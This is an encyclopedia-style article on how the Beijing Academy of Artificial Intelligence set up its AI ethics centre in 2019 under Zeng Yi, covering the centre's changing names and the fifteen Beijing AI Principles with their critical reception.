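# The Founding of the BAAI Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development in 2019

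## BAAI's first year and the place of ethics in its programme

The Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development works on the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence (AI) and is part of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. BAAI set it up in 2019 with Zeng Yi as director. Its name in documents from that year is the Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety. Zeng was also the lead drafter of BAAI's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, fifteen principles for the research, use and governance of AI that came out on 25 May 2019. He is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), a state research institute where, according to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Yi Zeng*, he is deputy director of a centre for brain-inspired intelligence.

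In 2019, BAAI mainly did basic research in computer science. The role of ethics in its work is easiest to judge from its founding and its dean's account of the first year.

### From a national plan to a city institute

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed for a "world-leading level" in AI by 2030. DigiChina, a research project on Chinese technology policy, translated it into English. Such national plans set a direction and leave ministries and local governments to find concrete measures, as Thomas Lehmann explained in DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020). Beijing's measure was the Zhiyuan Action Plan, which shares its name with BAAI, called Zhiyuan in Chinese. The city announced the plan and opened the institute on the same day, 14 November 2018, under the guidance of the Ministry of Science and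 Technology, according to Xinhua's *Beijing issues action plan to promote AI industry* (2018). The science minister and the mayor attended the ceremony, according to Deng's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Huang, the new dean, was a computer scientist at Peking University.

Two local authorities founded BAAI, the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission and the government of Haidian, the district where BAAI has its offices. Both are named as founders in Beijing Daily and in ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese. The ministry supported them, as did Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences (which included Zeng's employer) and companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and the image-recognition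 firm Megvii.

It is unclear whether ethics was part of the plan from the start. Xu Qiang, the head of the science commission, gave the plan four tasks: an open-source platform, the recruitment of talent, cooperation with partners at home and abroad, and, in Lehmann's English, a joint laboratory "to address core basic ethics questions". "Ethics" may well be a mistranslation. The Chinese words for "theory" (理论) and "ethics" (伦理) look and sound alike, and when the news site Huanqiu (环球网, 2019) covered BAAI's first joint laboratory in April 2019, it wrote of "core basic theoretical problems". The laboratories that BAAI went on to open that year worked on image recognition and dialogue. Lehmann found no major public document behind the plan, so there is no original text to check.

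BAAI is what Beijing calls a "new-type research and development institution". The city issued trial rules for such institutions in 2018, and had already set up one for brain research and one for quantum information. They are funded largely with public money but have more freedom than ordinary state institutes. BAAI can choose its own research tasks and decide how to spend its research funds, according to *北京缘何成为AI创新之源？* (Beijing Daily 北京日报, 2026). The science commission gave it 340 million yuan, roughly 50 million US dollars, for 2018 and 2019 together. Haidian contributed office space and help with its policies for attracting talent.

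### Huang's account of 31 October 2019

Huang reported on BAAI's first year at the opening of its first annual conference, a two-day meeting in Beijing with about 1,500 participants. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) has the fullest record of the speech, which covered four kinds of work: funding for individual scientists, laboratories shared with companies, datasets, and ethics.

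The funding for scientists came first. Through the BAAI Scholars plan the institute supported basic research in what Huang called major directions, and he named five:

- the mathematical foundations of AI
- machine learning
- natural language understanding
- information retrieval and mining
- computer architecture and chips

By the end of October 2019, BAAI had chosen 69 scholars, against a target of 100 for the year and 300 over three years. They were graded as chief scientists, project managers, researchers or young scientists, and their terms were unusually loose. Huanqiu reported in April that scholars received a lump sum and had full control over their technical approach, staff and spending. Huang said in Lehmann's DigiChina profile of the institute that they could take up any project not on an unpublished list of exclusions.

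Most scholars did this work while employed elsewhere. Lehmann counted 65 of them, slightly fewer than Huang, probably because his essay first appeared in a collection in October 2019. Only four worked in the private sector; the rest were at universities and research institutions. Two years later, Beijing Daily still described the scholars, by then 94, as part-time. A research direction at BAAI was thus mainly a way to fund researchers at other institutions, rather than a department.

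BAAI's joint laboratories were with Megvii, on model design and image perception, and with the online retailer JD, on dialogue systems that combine several media. Unusually, BAAI let the organisation that did the work own the results. The datasets Huang mentioned included one of multi-turn conversations and one for object detection, which he called the largest in the world. The first stage of the object-detection dataset, Objects365, had more than 600,000 images, in which annotators had drawn ten million boxes around objects of 365 everyday kinds. BAAI planned fifteen datasets over the next three years.

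Huang addressed ethics last, saying that BAAI had taken up research on the risks and ethics of AI, established the centre, and released the Beijing AI Principles, a "Beijing scheme" for guiding the technology's healthy development.

### A centre beside the research directions

In Huang's account, ethics had its own centre but was not among the directions in which BAAI funded scholars. This mattered because the Scholars plan was the institute's main way of supporting basic research. ChinAI put the support at about 71,000 US dollars a year per scholar. At that rate, 69 scholars would cost about 35 million yuan a year, a tenth of what the science commission had provided for 2018 and 2019. There is no record of how BAAI divided the rest or of the centre's budget. It is also unclear from Huang's speech whether any of the 69 worked on ethics.

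Huang's list of five directions may be incomplete, because it ends with 等, which in Chinese can either close a complete list or mean "and others". But DigiChina also kept Zeng's centre separate from the research directions. Lehmann listed four research focuses for BAAI, the same as Huang's without language understanding, and then separately listed two centres, Zeng's and one for open data under Tang Jie.

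Xu, Huang and Tang unveiled Tang's centre, the Data Openness Research Center, at the October conference. It was to set standards for open data, study the technology needed and build a platform for sharing. Zeng's centre, in Lehmann's description, was to explore principles of ethics and safety and ways to put them into practice. The work of both centres cut across the research directions and had users well outside BAAI. BAAI seems to have created centres for this sort of work and kept the scholar money for scientific problems, though two cases are weak evidence of a rule. If so, the separate status of ethics was not a demotion. The two centres were not quite equal, however, because Tang was BAAI's academic vice-dean as well as a professor at Tsinghua, which gave open data an advocate in the institute's management. There is no sign that Zeng held a comparable post at BAAI.

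The conference programme was arranged similarly. Huanqiu placed seven of the nine forums, including all five of Huang's directions, under frontier topics in basic theory. It listed autonomous driving under applications, and the forum on AI ethics, safety and governance under issues in the development of the industry. BAAI did bring in well-known speakers on ethics, including Wendell Wallach of Yale's bioethics centre, Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology, who advised the European Union on ethics, and Danit Gal of Cambridge. But Huanqiu named six of the seven members of BAAI's new academic advisory committee, and all six were computer scientists or engineers.

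Remarks at the same opening by Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, suggest what the government wanted from work on ethics. He said that strong AI was still remote and that people who expected it soon were giving in to needless fear. He also asked for attention to AI's effects on ethics, law and society, so that the technology would develop in a healthy way. Huang used nearly the same phrase about healthy development when discussing the Beijing AI Principles.

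It is unclear whether BAAI later made ethics a research direction, because no known dated list of its directions includes ethics. In June 2020 BAAI (2020) announced a forum on AI ethics, governance and sustainable development for its second conference. This was one of nineteen forums, and others dealt with start-ups, transport and women in AI, so its inclusion is weak evidence of research funding. An undated self-description by BAAI lists the "sustainable development of the human beings, environment and intelligence" among the institute's purposes but does not name ethics as a field of research. The programme did grow to include brain science, which had a forum in 2019 but was not among Huang's five directions. By 2023 BAAI had a research group called AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, which published a paper under that title (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Ethics could have been added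 in the same way, but there is no comparable document for it.

### Ding's doubts, and BAAI since

Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral student at Oxford, read a translation of Huang's speech and asked what BAAI was contributing. His test case was the Objects365 dataset. The paper introducing it came from Megvii, and its supervising author was Megvii's chief scientist. BAAI appeared in the acknowledgements, next to two established public funding programmes. Ding also questioned what BAAI added to the joint laboratories, since Megvii and JD could just as well have gone to Tsinghua. His "cynical take" in ChinAI was that BAAI's role was "PR-based, let the bureaucrats believe they are doing cool AI things", though he allowed that it might bring extra money or "some sort of coordinating power".

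Part of this follows from BAAI's own rules. If the partner owns the results, a successful joint laboratory would produce a Megvii paper with an acknowledgement to BAAI, and the authorship cannot show how much difference BAAI's support made. On the larger question, Huang said in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025) that the institute exists for "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do".

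By then he had WuDao as an example. In October 2020 BAAI brought together more than a hundred researchers from ten organisations to build very large AI models, and the city paid extra for the computing power. WuDao 2.0, released in 2021, had more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, both leading members of the project, founded Zhipu and Moonshot AI respectively, now two of China's best-known AI companies. This account comes from Beijing Daily, a city newspaper with reason to praise the city's investment. Even so, WuDao is strong evidence against Ding's cynical reading and fits his more generous guess about coordination rather well.

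Ding exempted ethics from his criticism, writing in ChinAI that he did not mean to deny that BAAI's work on ethics and safety was good. He referred readers to an earlier issue of the newsletter, which had covered the Beijing AI Principles. This is faint praise, and it rests on a published text; Ding did not examine the centre's research. Still, Ding, a sceptical outsider who could not see what BAAI added to image recognition, thought it had done something of its own in ethics, to which Huang had given one sentence.

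BAAI, now with Wang Zhongyuan as dean and Huang as chairman, concentrates on "world models", which predict how a physical scene will change, according to *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026) in National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). It has been on the US Entity List since 25 March 2025, so exporters need a licence to supply it with goods or technology subject to US export controls, and applications are refused by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) says BAAI was listed for seeking American products to support China's military modernisation and for developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. BAAI condemned the decision and asked Washington to reverse it, citing the openness of its research and its part in international dialogues on AI safety, according to Cheng's *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (2025).

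## How the centre was set up, named and given a director

BAAI set up the centre between its own opening, on 14 November 2018, and the second half of September 2019. No known document gives the day. The later limit comes from Zeng, Lu and colleagues' *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond* (2019), which lists Zeng's affiliations as CASIA, the "Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety" at BAAI, and the Berggruen Research Center at Peking University. The paper dates from September 2019 and cites an opinion poll that Ipsos published on the 12th of that month, so it was finished after that.

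On 31 October, Huang told BAAI's first conference that the institute had established the centre. The Chinese name in Huanqiu (环球网), 智源人工智能伦理与安全研究中心, matches the English one in the paper. Huang's speech shows that BAAI's management regarded the centre as part of the institute. The paper alone could not show this, because researchers write their own affiliations and Zeng might simply have given a name to his own work.

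### Whether the centre existed by May

The centre may be at least four months older than the paper. On 26 May 2019, the day after the Beijing AI Principles were released, Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) quoted "BAAI director Zeng Yi" on the need for global coordination. Zeng did not run BAAI, whose dean was Huang, so the title may refer to his role at the centre.

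Xinhua may have shortened "director of a research centre at BAAI" to "BAAI director", in which case Zeng already held the post in May. In Chinese, the head of an institute like BAAI is its 院长 and the head of a research centre is its 主任, but either word can become "director" in English. Huanqiu used 院长 for Huang and 主任 for Tang Jie, who ran the data centre. A reporter could also have mistaken Zeng, who presented the principles, for the head of the institute that released them.

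In its account of the release, BAAI instead introduced Zeng as a professor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had led the drafting, and did not mention a centre. This is only weak evidence that the centre had not been founded by May, since the account is about the principles and who endorsed them.

Huang's speech is slight evidence in the other direction, because he mentioned the centre before the principles. If he was listing them by date, the centre came before 25 May, but he may have been moving from the general to the particular. Together, the job title and the order of the speech make a founding by May somewhat more likely than not, though only the September date is secure.

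No known account of 25 May, when BAAI unveiled the principles, mentions an unveiling of the centre. Judging by their captions, BAAI's photographs from the day show the signing of the endorsement and Zeng explaining the principles. There is also no known charter or budget for the centre, or announcement by BAAI of its founding.

The openings of two other centres in Beijing that autumn are better documented. Tang's data centre was unveiled at the October conference. Zeng led the other, ChinUK, with the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price. *The Official Launch of ChinUK Centre for AI Ethics and Governance* (2019), by the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance, reports that it opened on 4 November 2019 with a ceremony at which Price and a vice-president of CASIA exchanged copies of a memorandum. BAAI may have founded its ethics centre by an internal decision, without a ceremony.

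### Three names

Institutions that write about Zeng have given the BAAI centre three names. The 2019 name, "Ethics and Safety", also appears in a biography of Zeng from GESDA, a Geneva foundation concerned with emerging science, and in the *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development* of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. Zeng edits the series, a collection of documents, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The Berggruen Institute and CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University, use "Ethics and Governance".

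The name "Ethics and Sustainable Development" appears in an article Zeng wrote for Huanqiu. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge and the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation in New York, also use this name and call Zeng the "founding director".

Most of these texts are undated, but the other positions they mention help to date them. Baidu Baike's *曾毅*, an entry on Zeng in a Chinese online encyclopedia, dates his seat on the national AI governance committee from 15 February 2019 and his place in an expert group at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, from 15 March 2020. A biography that includes either position was presumably written after he took it up.

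| Name of the centre | Source | Date of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and Safety | Zeng and colleagues | September 2019 |
| Ethics and Safety | Huanqiu, on Huang's speech | 31 October 2019 |
| Ethics and Safety | International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance | After 27 March 2020 |
| Ethics and Safety | GESDA | After 15 March 2020 |
| Ethics and Governance | Berggruen Institute | After 15 February 2019 |
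| Ethics and Governance | Tsinghua CISS | After 15 February 2019 |
| Ethics and Sustainable Development | Huanqiu, article by Zeng | After 12 June 2020 |
| Ethics and Sustainable Development | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | After 15 March 2020 |
| Ethics and Sustainable Development | Carnegie Council | After 15 March 2020 |

The date for the translation series depends on a public survey about facial recognition in the COVID-19 epidemic. The China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance's *Facial Recognition and Public Health Management Survey* (2020), published on 27 March, lists BAAI, ChinUK and a college at Tsinghua as the organisations responsible. The translation series attributes a later report on the results to BAAI's "Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety" and ChinUK, so the older name was probably still in use in the spring of 2020.

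The earliest datable use of "Sustainable Development" in the centre's name is by Zeng, who signed the article in Huanqiu as director of BAAI's 人工智能伦理与可持续发展中心, the Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development. The page has no date, but Zeng cites a report by the UN Secretary-General from 12 June 2020. Baidu Baike's source for his directorship is a piece on the news portal Sina from 27 August 2020, which may be the same article. Its headline is about sustainable development as a guide to using AI well. The name was therefore in use by late August 2020 and perhaps as early as June.

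Zeng's article also suggests why someone working on ethics would want the new name. It discusses how AI can serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending hunger to reducing inequality. Zeng argues that using AI in a field covered by one of the goals does not by itself advance that goal. For example, he thinks cameras that read pupils' expressions in class invade privacy and may teach children to hate the technology, so they fail as sustainable development even if they measure attention correctly. Similarly, he argues that data that authorities collected to control the epidemic had been useful, but that they would need people's consent again before using it for anything else. On this view, deciding whether a use of AI is sustainable includes reviewing its ethics. Zeng and colleagues had already criticised classroom cameras in the September 2019 paper, so at least some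 of the concerns stayed the same under the new name.

BAAI's conference changed its wording similarly. Its October 2019 forum was on AI ethics, safety and governance, while the one BAAI announced in June 2020 was on AI ethics, governance and sustainable development. This makes a deliberate change of emphasis at BAAI more plausible than an error in someone's biography. The centre's Chinese names also differ, so translation cannot explain the change.

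### One centre or several

This evidence fits a single centre that BAAI renamed in 2020, but no known document records the change. The continuity is an inference from the host and director being the same in every case, and from the fact that none of the biographies lists two BAAI ethics centres for Zeng. The title "founding director" does not settle the matter, since it would fit Zeng whether BAAI renamed the 2019 centre or opened a new one in 2020. GESDA's biography uses the older name at a time when the newer one may already have been in use, but biographies often go out of date, which is a more ordinary explanation than two centres with the same director.

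"Ethics and Governance" has the weakest support of the three. The Berggruen and Tsinghua biographies are almost identical, so one probably derives from the other, or both from a text that Zeng supplied, and they count as one piece of evidence. The name may come from confusion with another body, since both ChinUK and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance at CASIA have "Ethics and Governance" in their titles. Zeng is also founding director of the CASIA centre, according to BrainCog, the website of his research project. The translation series lists him as director of both the CASIA centre and BAAI's Ethics and Safety centre, so these two at least are separate bodies.

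But "Ethics and Governance" could also be an early name for the BAAI centre. The Berggruen Institute's profile of Zeng describes what he "will contribute" during the fellowship year, which suggests the institute wrote it near the start of his fellowship. If it wrote the whole profile between February and September 2019, "Ethics and Governance" would be the oldest of the names. The institute may equally have added the BAAI post to the profile later.

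### Zeng's path to the post

Zeng came to ethics from computer science. He joined CASIA in 2012, according to Baidu Baike, and rose from assistant researcher to full researcher. His field was brain-inspired AI, which borrows mechanisms from the nervous system. Much of this work uses spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons send each other brief pulses, as nerve cells do, instead of the continuous numbers used in ordinary networks. In 2018 he published a learning model based on the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, and applied it to drones. A 2016 paper was about robots that recognise themselves in a mirror, and a 2018 paper was also about self-recognition in robots.

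Baidu Baike lists 35 of Zeng's papers from 2012 to October 2019, and to judge by their titles, none is about ethics. The list is incomplete, since it omits the facial recognition paper, but it gives a fair idea of what he was known for. In a statement of research interests reproduced there, Zeng described intelligence at and beyond the human level as the ultimate goal of AI research, and studying the brain as an important way to reach it. He added that researchers must also pay attention to risk, safety and ethics, so that brain-inspired AI develops to people's benefit.

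Zeng's fellowship at the Berggruen Institute's China Center, from 2018 to 2020, was closer to the new job. The institute expected him to survey AI principles around the world and study how developers could build them into every stage of a system's life. He also led Linking AI Principles, an online platform for comparing sets of principles. This was good preparation for drafting a new set, which he had done for BAAI by May 2019.

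Zeng's seat on the national governance committee also gave him a role in policy. The committee belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which had guided BAAI's founding. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* also dates his membership from 2019. In June of that year the committee issued its own governance principles for AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence calls Zeng one of the main drafters, while the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs, credits him only with helping to produce the Chinese and English versions. By either account, he worked on Beijing's principles and the ministry's at about the same time. His UNESCO post, which biographies often mention next to the one at BAAI, came later and cannot have been a reason for choosing him.

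No known source describes how BAAI made the appointment, who took the decision, whether the institute considered anyone else, or how long the term was. Zeng kept his professorship, and CASIA's parent body, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was among BAAI's supporters, so the appointment may have needed little more than an agreement between institutions that already worked together. Because the centre's founding date is uncertain, it is also unclear whether BAAI made Zeng director because he had drafted its principles or he drafted them as director.

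It is equally unclear when his term ended. An April 2025 biography of Zeng for a Singapore government website lists him as dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and director of a Beijing laboratory for safe AI, but does not include the BAAI centre among his posts.

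## The Beijing AI Principles as evidence of the centre's mandate

There is no known charter or mission statement for the centre. The closest thing from BAAI's management is the phrase 人工智能风险伦理研究 (research on AI risk and ethics) in Huanqiu (环球网)'s report of Huang's October speech. This research was presumably the centre's job, though Huang only mentioned it alongside the centre. The same report lists tasks for Tang's data centre but none for Zeng's.

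Outsiders were a little more specific. Lehmann's description also included finding ways to put principles into practice. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report by a German institute that studies China, describes a centre for "investigating AI ethics, governance and solutions for sustainable development". By then the centre had its later name, which included "Sustainable Development", and the description may do little more than expand on it.

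The Beijing AI Principles, whose drafting Zeng led, are much longer than any of these descriptions, but they are indirect evidence of the centre's mandate. The centre may not have existed when BAAI released them, and they are meant for everyone who develops, uses or governs AI. They indicate what BAAI and Zeng thought the subject included, but what the centre had to do can only be inferred from them.

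### The survey of earlier principles

Zeng had studied other AI principles before he drafted a set for BAAI. In December 2018, five months before the release of the Beijing AI Principles, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared 27 sets, thirteen from academia, non-profits and other non-governmental bodies, four from governments and ten from industry. They included the Asilomar AI Principles of the Future of Life Institute, Google's principles and a code from Britain's House of Lords. The only set from China was the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, whose drafting Zeng had also led, according to MERICS.

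The paper uses ten manually chosen topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and advanced AI. It gives each topic a list of keywords and extends the lists with word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. For each keyword, it ranks other words by similarity and cuts off the ranking at the first word whose meaning has clearly drifted. The fairness list therefore also includes "unfair". A proposal counts as covering a topic if any of the topic's words appears in it even once.

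One proposal covered all ten topics. Companies wrote more about collaboration than the other groups and less about privacy and security. Governments wrote more about security and less about accountability, but the results for governments rest on only four documents. Counting words is also a crude way to measure what a text covers. Zeng and colleagues noted that "race" can refer to an arms race or to ethnicity, and that a missing topic may only reflect a different emphasis.

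They concluded that nobody should simply adopt one of the existing sets of principles, and that combining them in a common framework would be better. They wanted academia and industry to do more on safety. They also wanted long-term planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across the full range of mental tasks, and for superintelligence, which would surpass them. Most principles were "human-centered", but their last and more unusual recommendation was a "harmonious" design that would treat both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems".

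The Beijing AI Principles follow much of this advice. They contain keywords from all ten topics, or close variants, so they would probably get the highest possible score on the study's test. Safety, long-term planning and harmony each have a principle, although the one on harmony is much milder than the study's version.

BAAI later treated the survey as its own work. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) credits it to "researchers from the BAAI", and Huang is BAAI's dean. But the survey lists affiliations only with CASIA, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Berggruen Institute's China Center, and BAAI had opened only the month before. The survey is therefore good evidence of what Zeng brought to BAAI, but not of what BAAI had asked of him.

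### Release and endorsers

BAAI released the principles on Saturday 25 May 2019, the date Zeng gives in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a set of slides from November 2020. Some accounts, including a commentary by TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, give 28 May. The release cannot have been that late, because Xinhua reported it on 26 May. The text probably went online on 28 May.

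Five endorsers appear in BAAI's account of the day:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- CASIA
- the Institute of Computing Technology, also part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance

Xinhua described the alliance as a league involving firms such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. TechNode reported that the companies themselves endorsed the principles, which is probably an overstatement, since BAAI named the alliance but not the individual companies.

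It is also unclear how much the endorsers contributed to the text. Xinhua wrote that they unveiled it jointly with BAAI, and *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), a note by the law firm CMS, says they issued it jointly. MERICS described a deliberation involving universities and companies. According to BAAI, Zeng led the drafting, BAAI led the release, and the others endorsed the result. If the endorsers negotiated the wording, the principles are weaker evidence of what BAAI in particular wanted. No known source names Zeng's fellow drafters or describes a consultation. Huang's Chinese title for the text, 人工智能北京共识, means "Beijing Consensus on Artificial Intelligence" and is consistent with either account.

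### The fifteen principles

The Beijing AI Principles call themselves an "initiative" in the preamble, so they are not binding. Seven of the principles cover research and development, three cover use and five cover governance.

| Group | Principle | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Do Good | Benefits for society, humanity and the environment |
| Research and development | For Humanity | Human values, privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights |
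| Research and development | Be Responsible | Action by developers to reduce ethical, legal and social risks |
| Research and development | Control Risks | Robust, reliable and controllable systems |
| Research and development | Be Ethical | Less bias; more transparency and accountability |
| Research and development | Be Diverse and Inclusive | Benefits for people whom AI applications easily neglect |
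| Research and development | Open and Share | Open platforms; no monopolies over data or platforms |
| Use | Use Wisely and Properly | Enough knowledge among users to avoid misuse |
| Use | Informed-consent | Consent to effects on people's rights; ways to revoke data and services |
| Use | Education and Training | Help in adapting to AI, including psychologically |
| Governance | Optimizing Employment | Caution over applications with huge effects on jobs |
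| Governance | Harmony and Cooperation | Cooperation across fields, sectors and borders |
| Governance | Adaptation and Moderation | Rules that change as AI develops |
| Governance | Subdivision and Implementation | More detailed guidelines for particular fields |
| Governance | Long-term Planning | Research on the risks of much more capable AI |

Under Do Good, the broadest principle, developers should promote "the sustainable development of nature and society" and the well-being of society and ecology. The drafters seem to have assumed that these aims are compatible. The principle gives no guidance on how to weigh them when, for example, a system helps patients but uses a great deal of electricity.

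Under Control Risks, a more technical principle, developers should keep improving the maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability of their systems, and protect the data, the system itself and its surroundings. The principle covers both a leak of personal data and a self-driving car that hits someone, but it doesn't set a level of risk at which developers should hold a system back.

Harmony and Cooperation is mainly about relations between people and institutions. Its purpose is to avoid a "malicious AI race", share experience of governance and deal with the effects of AI "with the philosophy of 'Optimizing Symbiosis'". The drafters did not define this phrase. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a review of Chinese research on the subject, takes it to mean symbiosis between humans and AI and traces it to the traditional Chinese idea of harmony. Zeng's later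 slides support this reading, since they extend Confucian harmony from families and countries to humans and AI. But the principle's wording is closer to what Zeng said when he presented the principles in May 2019, when Xinhua quoted him on cooperation between organisations, institutions and countries "to achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis".

In an interview that Zhu quotes, Zeng called human-centred principles "somewhat short-sighted", partly because future AI might become conscious or a moral agent. He thought humans would then need to change as well. The Beijing AI Principles include none of this. Under "For Humanity", AI research should serve humanity and conform to human values, with no mention of anything humans might owe to AI. Either Zeng moderated his views for a text that others had to endorse, or he thought it was too early to include them.

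Long-term Planning is the principle most specific about the future. It encourages continued research into the risks that AGI, superintelligence and "Augmented Intelligence" might bring, and calls for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. It does not forecast when such systems might arrive or describe what could go wrong. Still, BAAI had endorsed studying these risks now, five months before Li Meng told its conference that strong AI was remote.

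### Words for safety and for sustainable development

The principles support both the 2019 name, "Ethics and Safety", and the later one, "Ethics and Sustainable Development". The word "safety" appears only under Control Risks, but risk also comes up under Be Responsible, Use Wisely and Properly, and Long-term Planning. Together, these four principles cover risks from careless users to superintelligence. Huang's phrase about research on risk and ethics fits them well.

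The Beijing AI Principles use the phrase "sustainable development" once, under Do Good. They also mention nature or the environment in the preamble, in Adaptation and Moderation, and in Long-term Planning, which says AI should stay "beneficial to society and nature". They do not mention the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which Zeng later made central to his article in Huanqiu.

In his November 2020 slides, Zeng sorted the world's principles by the vision behind them. He put the European Union's expert group under "trustworthy AI", Stanford under "human-centered" AI, and the Beijing AI Principles under "AI for Sustainable Development". He listed "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis" as a separate vision, although the Beijing text contains that phrase. So the principal drafter regarded sustainability as the main idea of the principles, at least by 2020. By then the centre's name had changed, and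 he may have been applying the new emphasis to a text written the year before. The wording of the principles better supports safety as the main idea, because Control Risks contains concrete demands and sustainable development is mostly a general aim. BAAI could have changed the name without going beyond the subjects in the principles.

### The resemblance to Western lists

MIT Technology Review found the principles "remarkably similar" to frameworks from Western companies and governments, and CMS also thought they were consistent with Western frameworks. TechNode was harsher, calling them "yet another list of feel-good sentiments" with no concrete steps for making systems that follow them.

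The Beijing AI Principles repeat much of what other sets of principles say, which is consistent with Zeng's aims. He had studied 26 foreign lists to combine their ideas. According to his slides, there were at least 76 sets worldwide by the end of October 2020, and none covered more than 70% of the detailed topics he was tracking. In his view, such sets "should not compete with each other" but should complete each other.

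The Beijing AI Principles also contain some original material. TechNode credited the drafters with acknowledging the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and thought their text had more substance than the principles released days earlier by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Zeng's own survey recorded that some others had already written about AGI, though most had not. Zhu considers "optimizing symbiosis" a distinctive concept. Zeng later proposed a related idea, harmonious symbiosis, as a core value for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Several Asian and African experts and government representatives approved, according to Zhu, but others could not accept the word "harmony". The version that all 193 member states adopted refers instead to "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Some of the idea seems to have survived in a line about coexistence between humans, other living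 beings and the environment.

TechNode's complaint about practice is harder to answer. The drafters called for more detailed guidelines under Subdivision and Implementation, and BAAI did publish a document on AI for children in 2020, but it was a second set of principles. Wu and colleagues argued that enforcing principles requires technology, such as methods for testing systems, explaining their decisions and training models without collecting everyone's data in one place, and that these techniques were not yet mature enough for widespread commercial use. Because Huang was a co-author, this comes close to an admission from BAAI that its principles could not yet have much effect on their own. No company is known to have changed a product because of them.

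### The principles and state surveillance

TechNode also objected that the principles were "hard to take seriously" while the Chinese government was using AI for mass surveillance, especially of ethnic minorities, though the commentary acknowledged that Zeng's team had probably written them in good faith. MERICS described the use of AI against Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang and named Megvii among the companies associated with software for tracking minorities. Megvii was a founding member of BAAI and its partner in an image perception laboratory, so the objection also applies to BAAI itself.

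Taken literally, the principles condemn such uses. Under For Humanity, developers should respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights, and nobody should use AI against people or to harm them. Under Informed-consent, people should understand and agree to AI's effects on their interests, which is incompatible with covert tracking. But the Beijing AI Principles call for privacy and the other values to be "sufficiently respected" without explaining how much is sufficient. They also do not mention the police or the state, or name any forbidden application.

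Zeng has been more direct elsewhere. In his slides, he again discussed facial and emotion recognition in classrooms, which he said had emerged in China, America and the EU and damages relations between teachers and pupils. He also criticised route-planning software for food delivery in China for pressing riders to go faster and faster at the risk of their lives. He reported that participants in a survey of 1,137 people about the COVID-19 epidemic still cared about privacy during it. Zhu similarly found that privacy was the most discussed ethical issue in 262 Chinese journal articles.

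This is good evidence that Zeng's concern for privacy is real, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, which is about the security services, because his examples are schools and companies. MERICS found the same pattern in Chinese data protection, where the emerging rules restricted companies but left the government almost free to use people's data for public security. It also argued that China's leaders see no contradiction in this, because they put security and stability before individual rights. On this reading, the phrase "community of common destiny" in the preamble is part of the party's political language. A state-backed institute may have had to include it, but the drafters gave no sign that they meant the principles to restrain the state.

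### The national principles of June 2019

On 17 June 2019, just over three weeks after BAAI's release, the Ministry of Science and Technology's governance committee issued eight principles. Zeng sat on the committee and worked on this text too. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) shows the overlap between the two sets. Both warn against monopolies over data and platforms, provide for people to revoke the use of their data, call for systems that others can trace and audit, and cover the whole life cycle of AI. Some of this was common in AI principles everywhere, but the similarities are consistent with the evidence that Zeng worked on both.

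The national committee gave fairness, privacy and shared responsibility a principle each, whereas the Beijing drafters mentioned privacy by name only once. But the committee left out employment and was vaguer about the future. The Chinese text by the 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019) refers to the potential risks of 更高级人工智能, "more advanced AI", and does not name AGI or superintelligence. The national principles also make respect for human rights and "safeguarding societal security" premises of AI development. MERICS understands societal security as stability on the party's terms. The Beijing AI Principles have no clause on societal security, which makes them slightly less open to the objection about surveillance.

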